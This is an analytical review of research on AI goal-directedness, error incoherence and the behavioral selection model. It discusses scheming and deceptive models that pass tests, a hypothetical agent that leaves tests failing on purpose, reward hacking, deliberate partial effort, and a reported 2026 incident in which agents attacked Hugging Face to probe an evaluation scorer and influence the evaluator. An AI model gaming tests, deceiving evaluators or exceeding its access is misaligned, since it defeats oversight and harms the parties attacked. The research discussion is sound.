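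Models usually reason longer on harder questions, which could by itself explain the result. To check, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as the others but much less consistent. By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every frontier model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also helped. With o4-mini, variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

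The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

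Hägele and colleagues tried to make something like a mesa-optimiser by training small transformers to copy the steps of an optimiser moving towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from thousands of starting points. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective before they could pursue it reliably.

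The conclusion is reasonable for this task, but the networks chose their outputs without randomness, so the variance measured how much the end points differed between starting points. The experiment didn't test whether the networks compared candidate steps internally or just learned a rule for the next step, so the results are evidence about copied optimisation but not about whether a mesa-optimiser formed.

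### What inconsistency shows about goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will often resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that this conclusion relies on an unusual meaning of "incoherent". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would make hardly any error, but nearly all of that error would count as incoherent. This definition therefore gives little reassurance about what the model could do if it pursued the wrong goal.

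One of the paper's authors replied that this would still be better, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and over time. That seems too optimistic, because a model can pursue the same unwanted goal every time and still produce inconsistent errors. Suppose a coding agent's goal is to finish early, so in every run it leaves one randomly chosen test out of ten failing. Each test passes in 90% of runs, which gives an error-incoherence of 90%. The agent's goal never changed, but the measure depends only on which tests passed.

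Whether a model's errors are mostly bias or mostly variance is a separate question from whether it is an optimiser. Barnett's lander goes to red ground every time, so its error would be all bias, yet it doesn't search. A planner with unreliable predictions could have a lot of variance.

RobertM also complained that the paper assumed away deceptive models. The author answered that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome we don't want. That would be true once the model acted, but if it answered correctly in every test, there would be no error to divide into bias and variance.

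They also disagreed about model size. RobertM thought that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. The author pointed to three settings, two of which showed a clear increase in incoherence with intelligence or size. One of those two was a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, organisations, AI models and famous humans for intelligence or coherence, which is weak evidence about how networks fail. In the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the paper's authors accepted that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They also revised their blog post.

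Even the finding about reasoning length may have a simpler explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the available answers than a short one. The questions themselves would then make longer answers vary more, whichever model produced them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that "incoherence" groups together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

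The study still gives a reason not to assume that every error serves a hidden objective. When Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected, it switched between the two options in almost every sample. Inferring a wish to survive from one of those answers would be a mistake, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was unusually high.

Hägele and colleagues also explain why their results don't extend to reward hacking. They divide bias into a part where the model departs from its training objective and a part where the training objective departs from what people intended. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. But they expect the second part to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

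### Trying and being able

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying very hard or because it lacks the ability. Measures such as MEG don't separate these explanations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its own abilities:

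$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

R_π is the score the model gets, R_π₀ is the score from acting at random, and Π_c contains the policies that have the same relevant abilities as the model. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a 15 cm tower, and the model is capable of building an 18 cm one, but it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

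Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to estimate the best a model could do. In one task, models had to estimate the heights of blocks from noisy measurements, which they could repeat any number of times. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any more.

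Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Their ranking was fairly similar across tasks and roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how hard current models try.

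The optimiser framing is useful here because it leads us to ask whether a model uses all its capabilities to pursue its goal. We shouldn't assume that it always does, but incomplete effort doesn't show that a model has no objective. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would compete with measuring blocks carefully. We could describe such a model as putting partial effort into the task, or full effort into a compromise between careful measurement and brevity or speed. We can't tell from the experiments which description is right, because they measured only commitment to the goal in the prompt.

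In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers varied an agent's surroundings and probed its activations for information about the goal, before and after it reasoned. The agent coped with instrumental goals and with changes that left the task equally difficult, but it was sensitive to cues that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task. A plain description of its behaviour would include this distraction, whereas saying "it wants to complete the task" would lead us to overlook it.

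Preferences that are consistent within one character may differ between characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a paragraph in the prompt told Gemma 3 which character to play. Using 500 tasks, the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each of 15 characters and for the model with no such instruction. They then grouped the results and selected one character from each group to get a set with clearly different preferences.

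This method treats a utility function as a property of the character rather than the weights. This fits Christiano's point that a prompt can change a system's goals. If changing a paragraph of the prompt yields a different objective, asking for the model's one true objective would be misleading, although the fitted utilities could still predict choices while the character stays the same.

### Several motives for the same behaviour

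In late 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about an AI's motivations before observing them. According to Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, we should expect an AI to have motivations that lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. Reinforcement learning usually does the selecting, but the model applies to any process that strengthens some patterns of thought and weakens others.

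Consider a coding agent that gets a reward whenever its program passes the tests. At least three kinds of motivation would do well:

- The agent wants the reward, or something closely tied to it, such as passing tests. Mallen and Shlegeris call this kind of agent a fitness-seeker.
- It wants something else in the long run and passes the tests because this will keep it in use. This makes it a schemer.
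- It has a jumble of habits and smaller motives that together happen to earn a high reward.

All three agents pass the tests in training. After release, if nobody checks the program, the fitness-seeker may do only enough to have passed the tests, while the schemer may look for a chance to pursue its own goal. The third agent's behaviour will depend on which of its habits the new situation triggers. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives these differences as the reason for telling motives apart.

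This is the 2019 argument about pseudo-alignment without the requirement for internal search, and it avoids Turner's objection because a motivation can be selected without being a desire for reward. It also distinguishes cases that a pure description of behaviour would merge. However, it predicts only a list of possibilities, and choosing among them requires a further assumption, such as which motivations are simplest or closest to what the model learned earlier. Shah raised a similar problem about objectives that merely fit the training data.

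*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* has other gaps, some of which its author acknowledges. It leaves out reflection, through which a capable AI might revise its own motives. A reader also asked what happens to the model if AIs keep learning after release, since selection would then continue and training would not be cleanly separated from deployment.

*From personas to intentions* suggests working backwards instead, using a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows. The post compares this with inverse reinforcement learning. Behaviour alone would leave the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, so the method's success would depend largely on whether the internal evidence could rule out some of the candidate principles.

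### A motive read from transcripts

METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026, as reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*).

This motive does more than summarise what the agents did, because it implies that they would have had less reason to attack if they had already known how the scorer worked. That prediction could turn out to be false, and the trivial objective R_π implies no such prediction. But the motive need not be a mesa-objective in the 2019 sense. The agents could have formed this aim in response to the evaluation and dropped it afterwards, and it may have been only a means to a better score.

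A commenter on an investigator's account of the incident, from Planned Obsolescence, proposed a simpler reading: the system was trying very hard to complete its task. Communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all help with that. On this reading, the apparent motives are instrumental goals, and the agents' final goal is the one they were given. This is close to what the optimiser framing would predict, and more informative than saying the agents' training generalised badly. It also explains why many different actions might serve one end, which would be a coincidence if each action came from a separate heuristic.

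The evidence is weakest on what the agents were trying to do. The reasoning an agent writes down may not be what produced its action, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Even an accurate transcript describes a plan within one task. Researchers could test whether the agents had a lasting interest in scorers by explaining the scoring to them in advance, in a contained test, and seeing whether they still looked for it.
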